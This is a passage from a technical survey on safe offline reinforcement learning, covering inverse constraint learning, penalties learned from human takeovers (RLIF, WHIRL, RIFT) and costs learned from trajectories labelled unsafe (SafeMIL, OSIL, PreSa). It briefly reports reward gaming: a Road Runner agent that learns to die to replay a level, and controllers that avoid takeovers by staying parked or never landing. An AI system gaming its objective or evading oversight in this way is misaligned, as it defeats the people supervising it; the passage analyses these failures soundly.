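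Even when there is a real hazard, the log may not reveal how large the penalty should be. Perfectly rational drivers who never take the short route would behave the same way with a penalty of 201 per fall as with one of a million. If they take it on one trip in five, the maximum-entropy model does give a figure, because the odds of 1 to 4 imply

$$\ln\tfrac14=\beta\,(10-p-8)$$

where $p$ is the average penalty per short trip. With $\beta=1$, $p$ is 3.4, or about 340 per fall. With $\beta=0.1$ it is 15.9, or about 1,590 per fall. The short trips alone can't distinguish careful drivers with a moderate fear of falling from careless drivers with a great one. Designers would have to estimate $\beta$ from other decisions, such as choices between two routes that are both known to be safe.

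Uncertainty about the reward causes a similar ambiguity. The driver who held 2 m/s seemed to be obeying a speed limit because we assumed the reward was $v$. Suppose the driver also cares about fuel, and the true reward is $v-v^2/4$. This is highest at 2 m/s, so the driver would choose that speed even without a limit. An algorithm that leaves fuel out of the reward would wrongly infer a speed limit.

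Learning the reward as well doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a network trained to predict its value, and violations on the running robot rose from 54.3 to 133.5 per episode. A network can predict the reward with little error and still be far off about how the reward changes with the action, which the KKT conditions depend on. Training the network to match the true reward's gradient as well reduced violations to 51.1, but designers who don't know the reward don't have its gradient to train on.

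*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization* (2023) learns a total reward from the demonstrations and splits it into a task part, based on features that the designers choose, and a remainder, which counts as the constraint. The method had higher success rates than earlier ones in new simulated situations, and it also worked with a real robot carrying a tray. However, the quality of the split depends on which features the designers choose. If they leave out fuel use, the method treats the driver's efforts to save fuel as part of the constraint.

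Even with a known reward and perfect demonstrators, many constraints can explain the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues show a grid on which three different forbidden regions explain the same path. Scobee and Sastry choose the smallest set of constraints that fits, which permits whatever the demonstrators had no reason to approach. A stricter method by Lindner and colleagues, which the survey also describes, doesn't require the reward and permits only policies whose average behaviour is a mixture of what the experts did. If the penalty is a weighted sum of measured features of behaviour, any such mixture is as safe as the policies in it, but the controller can do little that is new. Designers of a machine that works near a drop have good reason to start with the strict method and relax the constraint where they can check the ground.

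It also matters whether we infer a penalty or a constraint. Liu and colleagues explain this with a choice between two paths, and their argument also applies to the cart. A penalty of 3 on every short trip is enough to explain why drivers choose the long route, worth 8, over the short route, worth 10. If roadworks then reduce the value of the long route to 6, the short route is worth 7 after the penalty and the cart takes it, whereas a constraint would still forbid it. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue and colleagues (2025) reach a similar theoretical conclusion, that folding the constraint into the reward simplifies the learning problem but may not keep a policy safe in a new environment.

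More varied demonstrations can rule out some explanations for why people avoid something. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts a method that uses demonstrations from experts on several tasks, each with a known reward, and looks for one constraint that fits them all. If drivers with urgent parcels and drivers with fragile ones both avoid the drop, a preference for speed or smooth ground is a less likely reason. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with logs that don't record each person's preferences. It sorts the trajectories into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group, and attributes what the groups have in common to the constraint. This suits a site with many operators, but if they all learned the same unnecessary habit from one instructor,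 the method could mistake that habit for a constraint.

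## What does a human takeover reveal about danger?

Inferring a constraint from uninterrupted driving requires a guess about what the drivers would have done without it. A takeover gives more direct evidence. Suppose the goods cart now drives itself while a supervisor watches with a stop button. When the supervisor presses the button, the log records a state in which a person decided that the cart should not continue alone.

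Designers can turn a takeover into a hazard penalty by penalising the step just before it, or by training a network to predict which actions will lead to a takeover and penalising those. Most of this research uses a live machine with a person standing by, so it isn't strictly offline reinforcement learning. But the same takeover labels can come from any log that records who was in control.

### Learning to block actions

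In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a learning program play Atari video games for the first four and a half hours of its training. When the program proposed an action that looked catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. A classifier trained on the blocked and permitted actions did the blocking from then on. This classifier learned from attempts that a person had stopped, whereas the fear model of Lipton and colleagues needed real catastrophes.

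In two of the three games, Pong and Space Invaders, the program caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier classifier for that game had failed because it didn't recognise the top right corner of the screen as dangerous. After 16 million frames, the program learned to wait there and die, which let it replay a level where it scored well. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

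They also estimated how long a person has to watch:

$$\text{time}=\text{time per observation}\times\text{observations per attempt}\times\text{attempts needed}$$

For Pong this came to $0.8\times166\times120$ seconds, or about four and a half hours. If the program had attempted a catastrophic action only once in 100,000 observations, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Each new label takes more supervision as a program becomes safer, which is a good reason to reuse takeovers that are already logged.

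In these games, a person could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment, but the cart can still fall if full braking starts too late.

### Penalising the step before a takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the takeover as the only source of reward. The last step before a person takes control gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to make takeovers rare. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a −1 that arrives ten steps after an action lowers that action's value by about 0.9, so the penalty also discourages the earlier decisions that led to the takeover.

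Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A controller that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while one that learns to avoid takeovers learns not to get so close. The second approach requires the driver to recognise danger but not to be good at escaping it.

The method depends on people stepping in when the machine acts badly. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors, who usually took over when a reference value function rated their own action clearly above the machine's. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the controller scored 64 with the weakest supervisors, who had about 10% of an expert's skill. It scored 28 when takeovers happened at random moments, and a controller that copied the corrections scored 29.

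With a real person supervising a real robot arm, the method learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. In both tasks, the robot kept collecting new attempts under supervision as it learned.

### Predicting the next takeover

Luo and colleagues also describe a 2020 navigation system, in which Kahn and colleagues trained a model to predict where a person would stop a robot and steered the robot away from those places. In September 2026, Yin and colleagues applied a similar idea to a robot hand with 16 joints. Their method, WHIRL, also trains on the live robot. It starts with a controller cloned from 15 to 30 demonstrations and learns small corrections to the controller's actions.

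WHIRL learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen one step after an action. The model has separate outputs, or heads, for the next state, the reward, the end of the episode and the probability $\hat p_{t+1}$ that a person will be in control. The training loss adds up the errors of all four:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{state}}+\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\mathcal L_{\text{end}}-m_t\bigl[i_{t+1}\log\hat p_{t+1}+(1-i_{t+1})\log(1-\hat p_{t+1})\bigr]$$

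The label $i_{t+1}$ is 1 if the operator's foot pedal is down at the next step and 0 otherwise. The factor $m_t$ is 0 for recordings without pedal data, which excludes them from this head's loss but still lets them train the other heads. If the head predicts a 10% chance of a takeover, its loss is 2.3 when the takeover happens and 0.1 when it doesn't. The pedal stays down throughout a rescue, so the head also learns to flag mid-rescue states, including some that are safe.

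The policy then learns to choose actions with a high value from the critic and a high score on

$$\hat r-\hat d-0.4\,\hat p-u$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d$ is the probability that the episode ends, and $u$ is the disagreement among five models of the robot's motion. The hazard penalty is the term $0.4\,\hat p$.

Yin and colleagues keep this penalty out of the critic's learning target because a predicted takeover reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as the danger. If they subtracted the penalty from the reward, every update would pass some of it back to earlier states, and the critic's estimate of the task return would gradually come to reflect those habits. Suppose a supervisor always takes control of the cart at one gate to greet a colleague. Subtracting the penalty from the reward would lower the value of every road that leads to the gate, whereas in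 WHIRL the penalty affects only the choice of action at the gate.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found a similar separation useful in Q-OIL, where the operator's signal is a bonus for steps under human control rather than a penalty. When a single critic learned from both the bonus and the task reward, the bonus spread to the states before each takeover, so the robot learned to value getting into trouble. Performance fell as the bonus grew. With a second critic that kept the bonus out of the long-term estimates, performance was stable across a fiftyfold range of bonus sizes.

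However, keeping the penalty separate from the reward shortens the warning it gives. With WHIRL's discount factor of 0.97, a penalty in the reward would keep about 22% of its size 50 steps before the takeover. WHIRL's own penalty covers only the next step, which is 0.05 seconds at 20 commands per second. That helps when operators step in while the machine can still recover, but if they usually step in later, the warning also comes too late. Yin and colleagues also overstate their case when they claim that their design leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The critic still estimates the task return, but the policy maximises a sum that includes the takeover term, so it can give up task reward to avoid a takeover.

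WHIRL was tested on five tasks with a real robot. The middle column below shows results for a version that also learned from takeovers but had no world model.

| Task | Cloned controller | Takeovers, no world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO object | 19/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 13/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull open a drawer | 11/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
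| Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | 7/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

The operator could not correct the robot during these tests, so the success counts don't depend on when someone chose to press the pedal. WHIRL did better on every task. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time on each of the first three tasks and between 7% and 10% of the time on the two drawer tasks. After a correction for testing five tasks, only the pick-and-place result would still be significant at the 5% level.

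WHIRL also needed less human control during training. On the drawer-opening task, the final share of steps under human control was 0.018, compared with 0.113 without the world model. Yin and colleagues then set only the weight of the takeover term to zero on two tasks. The robot took longer to reach the point of needing almost no help, so the term accounted for some of the improvement. But each result comes from a single training run with one operator, who knew which method was running and decided when to press the pedal. Neither the success counts nor the share of human control measures danger directly, since a timeout counts as a failure just as a dropped object does.

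### How a controller can avoid takeovers and do nothing useful

A cart that never leaves its parking space will rarely alarm anyone. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain when this becomes a problem. They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

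If policies can choose actions at random, the possible values of $d^\pi$ form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, usually in many dimensions. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that a person takes over after action $a$ in state $s$. The takeover rate of a policy is then the weighted sum

$$I(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The takeover rate is a linear function of $d$, so the policies that minimise it make up a face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole side. Minimising takeovers doesn't favour any point on this face over another.

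Suppose the cart chooses once per trip between the short route, the long route and staying parked. The policies that mix these options form a triangle with one option at each corner. If the supervisor takes over whenever the cart enters the short route, the policies without takeovers lie on the edge between the long route and staying parked. These policies all avoid takeovers equally well, but their task reward falls from 8 for always taking the long route to 0 for always staying parked.

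Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative takeovers are by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face. A small difference means avoiding takeovers nearly determines how well the machine does its job. Here the difference is 8. More takeovers of the same kind wouldn't reduce it, because they would still give no reason to prefer the long route to the parking space. If the supervisor also took over whenever the cart stayed parked, only the long route would remain on the face and the difference would be zero.

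The face also depends on an action's consequences. It excludes an action that nobody would interrupt if that action leads to a state where a takeover is unavoidable, much as a safe-looking action can lead to an infeasible state.

### Using an earlier policy to choose

Their method, RIFT, settles the choice by staying close to a prior policy $\pi_0$, such as one cloned from demonstrations. It maximises

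$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\bigr)\Bigr)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the prior's and $\omega$ sets how much that matters. For a single choice, the solution is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$$

Suppose a cloned cart takes the short route on 50% of trips and the long route on 45%, and stays parked on 5%. If the supervisor always interrupts the short route, the cart still takes it on 27% of trips with $\omega=1$. With $\omega=0.1$, it almost never does, and instead takes the long route on 90% of trips and stays parked on 10%. Pronovost and colleagues show that RLIF, which uses an algorithm that favours varied actions, behaves as if its prior chose every action equally often, so it would take the long route on half the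 trips and stay parked on the other half. RIFT does better here only because the clone rarely stayed parked. If the clone's figures for the long route and staying parked were swapped, RIFT would leave the cart parked on 90% of trips.

In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RIFT learned to land, while RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues also tested a less reliable supervisor, which normally took over when the lander's action was much worse than the best one. The table gives the share of successful landings.

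| Supervisor's error | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62–0.66 | 0.99 |
| Takeover comes 20 steps late | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Takeover comes 64 steps late | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 99% chance of missing a needed takeover at each step | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Needless takeover in 90% of episodes | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Needless takeover in 99% of episodes | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Random misses do little harm to RIFT because they only shrink the penalty. If the supervisor misses 99% of the moments that call for a takeover, the average penalty falls from 1 to 0.01, which is still ten times the value of $\omega$ in this experiment. Needless takeovers do more damage because each one ends the episode, so the learner gets no data on what would have come next. Misses are also more harmful when they aren't random. If supervisors always miss the same hazard because they can't see it from where they stand, that hazard gets no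 penalty.

The experiments favoured RIFT in some ways, because the supervisors were software and the prior policies were clones of an optimal controller, though some were much better than others. When Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior only on takeovers, it landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it because the prior contained no other information about the task.

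The earlier warning against logging an emergency stop as a plain ending also applies to takeovers. Pronovost and colleagues logged takeovers as plain endings and set the penalty to zero, which should have left the policy the same as the prior. Instead, the policy learned to avoid takeovers, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy is to use $-e+\gamma V(s')$ as the target, where $e$ is 1 if a takeover occurred.

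### What people react to

RLIF penalizes the last action before a takeover, but an eight-person study by Teegavarapu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that this action deserves the penalty. People in the study tended to step in when a simulated robot arm stopped making progress. The study produced 24 training runs on three tasks, with about 200,000 recorded steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues also trained a strong controller for each task and used its value function to evaluate every action.

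The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but the value of the state had usually levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. People were therefore reacting to a stretch of behaviour rather than one bad move.

The human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person. About 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from its goal than before. These results support Luo and colleagues' decision not to copy corrections but weaken their assumption that the timing of a takeover identifies a bad action. In a separate test, four people supervised RLIF on two of the simulated tasks, and it failed to learn either within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

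Teegavarapu and colleagues then tried to predict takeovers from recent progress. On held-out data, their rule caught 61% of the steps with a takeover, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the quality of the current action did worse, catching 45% of those steps with 11% of its alarms correct. A trained network might do better than either rule, but a penalty based on the progress rule would usually fall on steps where nobody intervened.

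None of this shows that people ignore danger. The finding partly reflects the instructions, which told participants to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. The arm was also simulated, so it couldn't hurt anyone or break anything. Someone supervising a cart beside a real drop may well react to different things.

### Training from stored takeovers

*ROVE* (2026) comes closest to the offline setting. It trains a new policy from stored recordings of a humanoid robot attempting a task and a person taking over when the robot is about to fail. This cycle of recording and training can be repeated, but the robot doesn't learn while it is moving. After three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

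The operator controls the robot's whole body and needs time to adjust after taking over. During that time the robot often hesitates or pulls back its hand. *ROVE* gives each ordinary step a reward of −1 and subtracts 500 at the end of this adjustment period, not at the start of the takeover. Everything before the penalty, including the hesitation, has a low value, while the value of the recovery that follows reflects only the steps still needed to finish. If the penalty came at the start, the hesitant movements would look like part of a successful recovery.

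With other settings equal, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (65%) on the whiteboard task with the later penalty and 10 of 20 (50%) with the earlier one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A policy that copied all the human corrections did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone, which is a clearer warning about operator data.

Parts of the other methods could use stored logs. RLIF's labels require only the executed actions and a record of who was in control. Saunders and colleagues' classifier also needs the machine's proposed actions. WHIRL trains its takeover head with ordinary supervised learning, so designers could train it on a log and use it with one of the offline methods described earlier. Pronovost and colleagues say that RIFT can run offline, but they collected new episodes throughout their experiments.

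Takeovers have a large advantage over accidents as offline data because they are more frequent. If supervisors interrupt 20% of the cart's short trips and none of its long ones, a thousand short trips give about 200 takeovers, compared with ten falls if nobody had intervened. The penalty can also be smaller, since anything above $(10-8)/0.2=10$ per takeover makes the long route better, whereas a penalty on falls had to exceed 200.

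But a stored log records only how people reacted to the old controller. If the new one gets into trouble in a different way, as the Road Runner program did, nobody is there to label it. A takeover can also prevent the harm that the designers want to learn about, so that harm never appears in the log.

### Late, cautious and unexplained takeovers

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s and the supervisor needs one second to react. A supervisor who notices the danger 4 m from the edge presses the button at 2 m, just in time for full braking. At ten steps per second, the label comes ten steps after the behaviour that caused concern. If the cart's own controller has begun to brake gently in the meantime, RLIF assigns the −1 to the braking. With enough data, the critic can learn that braking usually prevents takeovers, but a small log may not contain enough examples to show this. Shifting each label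 back by the usual reaction time would help if that time were known and fairly constant.

Supervisors also differ in how much risk they accept. One might take over when the cart is 4 m from the edge, and another at 2.5 m. If the cautious one works 70% of the shifts, a predictor trained on the combined log will give a takeover probability of about 0.7 at 3 m, although the cart could still stop with a metre to spare. That probability depends more on the shift rota than on the danger. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that WHIRL inherits its operator's threshold and may need recalibration for someone more or less cautious. Designers who know which supervisor was on duty could give the predictor that as an input and then choose whose level of caution to apply.

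The reason for a takeover matters even more. Suppose supervisors take over on 5% of trips on the long route because the cart hesitates at a junction, and on 2% of trips on the short route because it drifts towards the drop. If both kinds of takeover are logged the same way, a penalty on takeovers further favours the short route. Raising the penalty doesn't fix this, because it makes the long route score even worse by comparison.

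Yin and colleagues dealt with this by deciding in advance that the operator could press the pedal only when the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped an object, or was visibly losing one. Operators of existing machines rarely work under such narrow rules, so their logs need a field for the cause of each takeover, as Gao and colleagues recommend.

Logs also need to record whether a person or software took over. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), software decides when to interrupt a learning robot and supplies most of the corrections. People controlled the robot for less than 1% of the time on average. The system stores human and automated corrections together as demonstrations, so a designer who treats every stored correction as a sign of human concern would mostly be learning how the software behaves.

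## What can be learned from recordings that people have marked as unsafe?

A takeover marks a specific moment in a recording, but often a person only reviews the finished recording and marks all of it as unsafe. Suppose the goods cart makes a trip of 100 steps and drives too close to the drop in one of them. If the designers copy the trip's label to every step, 99 of the 100 labels are wrong.

With enough trips, copying can still work. Suppose people review 1,000 such trips and mark 200 as unsafe. Copying then mislabels 19,800 steps. But a step that all the trips share, such as leaving the depot, gets a safe label 800 times and an unsafe label 200 times, while the hazardous step gets only unsafe labels. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show that a classifier trained on copied labels estimates the probability that a step is safe as

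$$\hat p=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the step appears in recordings labelled safe and unsafe. This gives 0.8 for leaving the depot and 0 for the hazardous step. The method assigns a cost of 1 to any step below 0.5.

The method flags a harmless step if it appears more often in unsafe recordings than in safe ones. If the cart enters the short route on 300 trips and goes too close to the drop on 200 of them, the entrance gets 0.33. The mix of recordings can cause the same error. If the reviewers keep all 200 unsafe trips but only 100 safe ones, leaving the depot also gets 0.33, so the cart is penalised for starting a trip. Chirra and colleagues prove that such errors can only make the penalty too high, as long as the labels are correct and cover every state and action. Labelling shorter segments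 reduces the errors but takes more of the reviewers' time.

### Finding the steps that explain a label

Multiple-instance learning is used when groups of items, called bags, have labels but the individual items don't. A bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item. Here a trip can be the bag and its steps the items, so that a trip is unsafe if at least one step is hazardous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) applies the same rule to stretches of several steps, so that a trip is unsafe if any stretch of it is unsafe.

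Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, use a related idea. They train a network to give each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and multiply the factors to get the probability that the trip contains no violation:

$$P(\text{no violation})=\prod_t p_t,\qquad \hat c_t=-\log p_t$$

One low factor is enough to explain an unsafe label. If 99 steps have a factor of 0.999 and one has 0.1, the trip's predicted probability of being safe is 0.09. The learned cost $\hat c_t$ is 2.3 for the low-factor step and 0.001 for each of the others. A step that is common on safe trips has to keep a factor near 1, or the network would predict violations on those trips too.

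Low and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated tasks. They labelled a recording, or its opening part, as unsafe when its total cost exceeded 25. With at most 1,000 labelled recordings per task, the average cost stayed below 25 on every task. The learned cost usually peaked near the step where the true total passed 25, which is when the recording became unsafe. In another test, a person labelled 100 recordings per training run according to whether a running robot fell. The robot then fell less often with the resulting controller than with two alternatives. However, the controllers in these tests collected new recordings as they learned, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a fixed log.

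### Comparing groups of trips with SafeMIL

SafeMIL uses a fixed log made up of a small set of non-preferred trajectories and a larger unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe ones. It doesn't require recordings that people have confirmed as safe. Its bags contain whole trajectories, or short stretches of them, rather than the individual steps of one trajectory.

The algorithm draws one bag of $K$ trips from the marked set and another from the unlabelled set. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trips is safe, the second bag contains at least one safe trip with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. For $\alpha=0.1$, this is 57% with 8 trips and almost 100% with 128. A network $\hat c(s,a)$ estimates the cost of each step, and a bag's score is the average estimated cost of its trips:

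$$S(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)$$

The network learns to give the marked bag $B_N$ a higher score than the unlabelled bag $B_U$ by minimising

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{e^{S(B_N)}}{e^{S(B_N)}+e^{S(B_U)}}\right]$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the marked bag scores 2 higher. Raising the penalty for a step that is equally common in both bags raises both scores and does not lower the loss. The penalty therefore rises mainly for steps that are more common in marked trips.

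Burnwal and colleagues prove that the marked bag should score higher whenever the unlabelled bag contains a safe trip, but they assume that all unsafe trips have about the same total penalty. Without that assumption, an unlabelled bag with one safe trip and several unusually dangerous ones could score higher. Large bags probably help more because they average out chance. In the experiments, each bag contained 128 stretches of 5 or 10 steps. A random 5-step stretch of the cart's 100-step unsafe trip includes the hazardous step only about 5% of the time, so we can learn little from a single stretch. A marked bag of 128 would include about seven stretches with the hazardous step, compared with one or two in an unlabelled bag if a fifth of the unlabelled trips were unsafe.

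SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled trips, giving each one the weight

$$w(\tau)=\exp\left(-\frac1\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

With $\beta=0.5$, a trip whose estimated cost is 0.5 higher than another's counts 37% as much. The method doesn't use a reward, so its performance depends on the unlabelled trips already being good examples of the task.

Burnwal and colleagues used 50 marked and 200 unlabelled trajectories for each of six DSRL tasks. No person did the marking. The marked trajectories came from the highest-cost quarter of the data and the safe ones from the lowest-cost quarter, all with at least half the maximum reward. This made the two kinds easy to tell apart. For the walking robot, their average costs were 325 and 12. The selection left out trajectories with intermediate costs, whereas a human log would contain many borderline ones.

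The table shows each policy's cost minus the cost of a COptiDICE policy trained with the true costs and rewards. T-REX learns a reward that ranks unlabelled trajectories above marked ones, which makes it similar to SafeMIL with one trajectory per bag. SafeDICE estimates how often a safe policy would visit each state and action.

| Task | Cloning | T-REX | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
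| Walking robot, speed limit | 14.72 | 9.28 | 6.91 | 1.19 |
| Swimming robot, speed limit | 89.79 | 60.43 | 142.58 | 10.16 |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 38.51 | 25.68 | 40.96 | 0.86 |
| Circle within a boundary | 83.38 | 4.83 | 65.36 | 39.18 |
| Reach goals among obstacles | 10.33 | 10.97 | 11.08 | 5.61 |
| Press buttons | −10.69 | −15.14 | −11.07 | −10.26 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four tasks and kept at least 85% of the normalised return of plain cloning on all six. On the circle task, T-REX was much safer, and the worst fifth of SafeMIL's runs had a cost 107 above the reference policy's. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative, but they compare each method's difference from the reference policy's cost, not its full cost. On the four-legged robot, the improvement is 30 times by this measure. If the reference policy's cost were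 15, SafeMIL's full cost would be about 16 and the best alternative's about 41, an improvement of 2.6 times. Matching COptiDICE also doesn't show that a policy is safe, since COptiDICE often exceeded its limits in the benchmark results described earlier.

### Adding a cost critic

SafeMIL weights whole trips, so one bad manoeuvre reduces the weight given to all the good driving in the same trip. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) instead uses the learned cost to train a cost critic, so the policy can avoid actions that lead to costs later. Its mixed set also includes trajectories of intermediate cost.

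OSIL compares single stretches of five steps instead of bags. A second loss term gives steps from the same stretch similar internal representations. This may spread some of the blame to the steps around a hazard, which could provide an earlier warning or penalise harmless steps. The policy then minimises

$$-\mathbb E\left[\log\pi(a|s)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[Q_{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\right]$$

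The first term trains the policy to copy recorded actions, and the second penalises the predicted total cost from the start of a trajectory. The weight $\alpha$ grows when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones. If the predicted cost is 1 higher on average, $\alpha$ is about 2.7 times its base value, and if it is 1 lower, about 0.37 times. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this rule contains no cost limit, so the designers choose a base value and have to test how safe the resulting policy is.

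The experiments used the same six tasks and 50 marked trajectories per task, again with simulated labels. On average, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on hazard penalties than the best alternative, measured from the penalty of a reference policy. On the circle task, OSIL became gradually less safe as the number of marked trajectories fell to 20, 10 and 5, but it still beat the alternatives.

Both methods require the marked trips to earn a high return. Trips with speeding or running red lights fit this requirement better than accidents do, since a cart that falls never delivers its load and so earns little. When Burnwal and colleagues used costly trajectories with low returns as the marked set on two tasks, neither OSIL nor any of the alternatives learned a safe policy. They explain that a small set can't cover the many ways to do a task badly. Designers may therefore find these methods less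 useful than they would expect from the number of accident recordings they have.

### Training the policy directly from labels

A small error in a learned cost can add up over a long task. A model that underestimates the cost by 0.01 per step is off by 10 after 1,000 steps, enough to hide a violation of a limit of 10. For this reason, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, do not learn reward or cost models. Their method, PreSa, uses two kinds of human judgment about short segments of behaviour. People choose which of two segments does the task better, and they separately label each segment as safe or unsafe.

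PreSa first clones all the segments to get a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then scores a segment $\sigma$ by how much more likely the new policy makes its actions:

$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

Safe segments should score above the average $z$ and unsafe ones below it. With $y=1$ for safe and $y=-1$ for unsafe, the method turns the score into a probability that the policy has classified the segment correctly, and requires

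$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-y(\psi(\sigma)-z)}}\right]\ge\delta$$

A safe segment that scores 3 above the average, or an unsafe one that scores 3 below it, counts as about 95% correct. PreSa makes the segments that people preferred more likely while meeting this constraint, using a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two aims.

This doesn't solve the problem of identifying which step made a segment unsafe. With $\beta=1$ and no discounting, the policy can lower a 64-step segment's score by 3 by making one dangerous action 20 times less likely, or by making all 64 actions about 5% less likely. The safety label alone gives no reason to prefer either change. Only other segments that share some of the same steps can provide the evidence needed to choose between them.

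In the main tests, Gong and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of segments per task and computed the preferences and safety labels from the simulator's rewards and costs. The table gives averages over all 38 DSRL tasks. The last two methods were given the true rewards and costs, and their results are the same as in the earlier benchmark table.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
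|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.25, 1.23 | 0.41, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.51 |
| Learned reward and cost models, then a constrained decision transformer | 0.32, 1.70 | 0.59, 1.49 | 0.37, 1.25 |
| Cloning segments labelled safe | 0.38, 1.34 | 0.53, 2.11 | 0.10, 0.17 |
| Cloning trajectories within the limit | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |

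PreSa met the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, the same number as cloning with true costs. The version with separate models met it on at most 12. This fits the argument about accumulating errors but doesn't prove it. Even with true costs, the constrained decision transformer's cost stays close to the limit, so small errors in a learned cost could push it over. A more cautious algorithm might have done better with the same models. PreSa also earned less reward than the separate-model version in all three groups, and its average cost on Safety Gymnasium was above the limit.

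Far fewer labels may be enough. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, PreSa's average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000. The balance between safe and unsafe segments mattered more. In one task, almost 80% of the segments were unsafe under the strictest limit. PreSa corrects for this imbalance by weighting safe and unsafe segments differently. Without the weights, the average cost on four tasks rose from 0.29 to 3.72.

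Gong and colleagues also tested PreSa with human labels on two simulated driving tasks. People who didn't know which method had produced each drive rated 87% of PreSa's drives at an intersection and 83% of its U-turns as safe, compared with 70% and 55% for the version with separate models. A policy trained on a single preference combining performance and safety reached 80% and 73%. With only 30 test drives per method on each task, PreSa's lead over that policy could easily be due to chance. People still judged about one in seven of PreSa's drives unsafe.

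### Does it help to keep a separate penalty?

Designers can check a separate cost model for mistakes before they train a controller by running it on old recordings and looking at which steps score highest. In the OSIL experiments, Burnwal and colleagues compared predicted and true total costs and found a close match on three tasks but only a partial one on the other three. A site without true costs could still have an experienced driver review the high-scoring steps. If the predicted cost is wrongly high at the depot gate, the designers can correct the labels and retrain, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Road Runner classifier. PreSa's policy also gives each action a score, the logarithm of its probability ratio, but a low score can mean either that the action is dangerous or that it is merely slow.

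Designers can also reuse a cost that is separate from the reward. Chirra and colleagues used a cost learned from one agent to train a simulated agent with a different body, without collecting more labels. If the cart's site opened a new depot, the designers could keep the cost for driving near the drop and change only the delivery reward. With PreSa, they could keep the old safety labels but would need new comparisons for the new task and have to retrain the policy. In either case, they could not learn about hazards that exist only at the new depot from the old labels.

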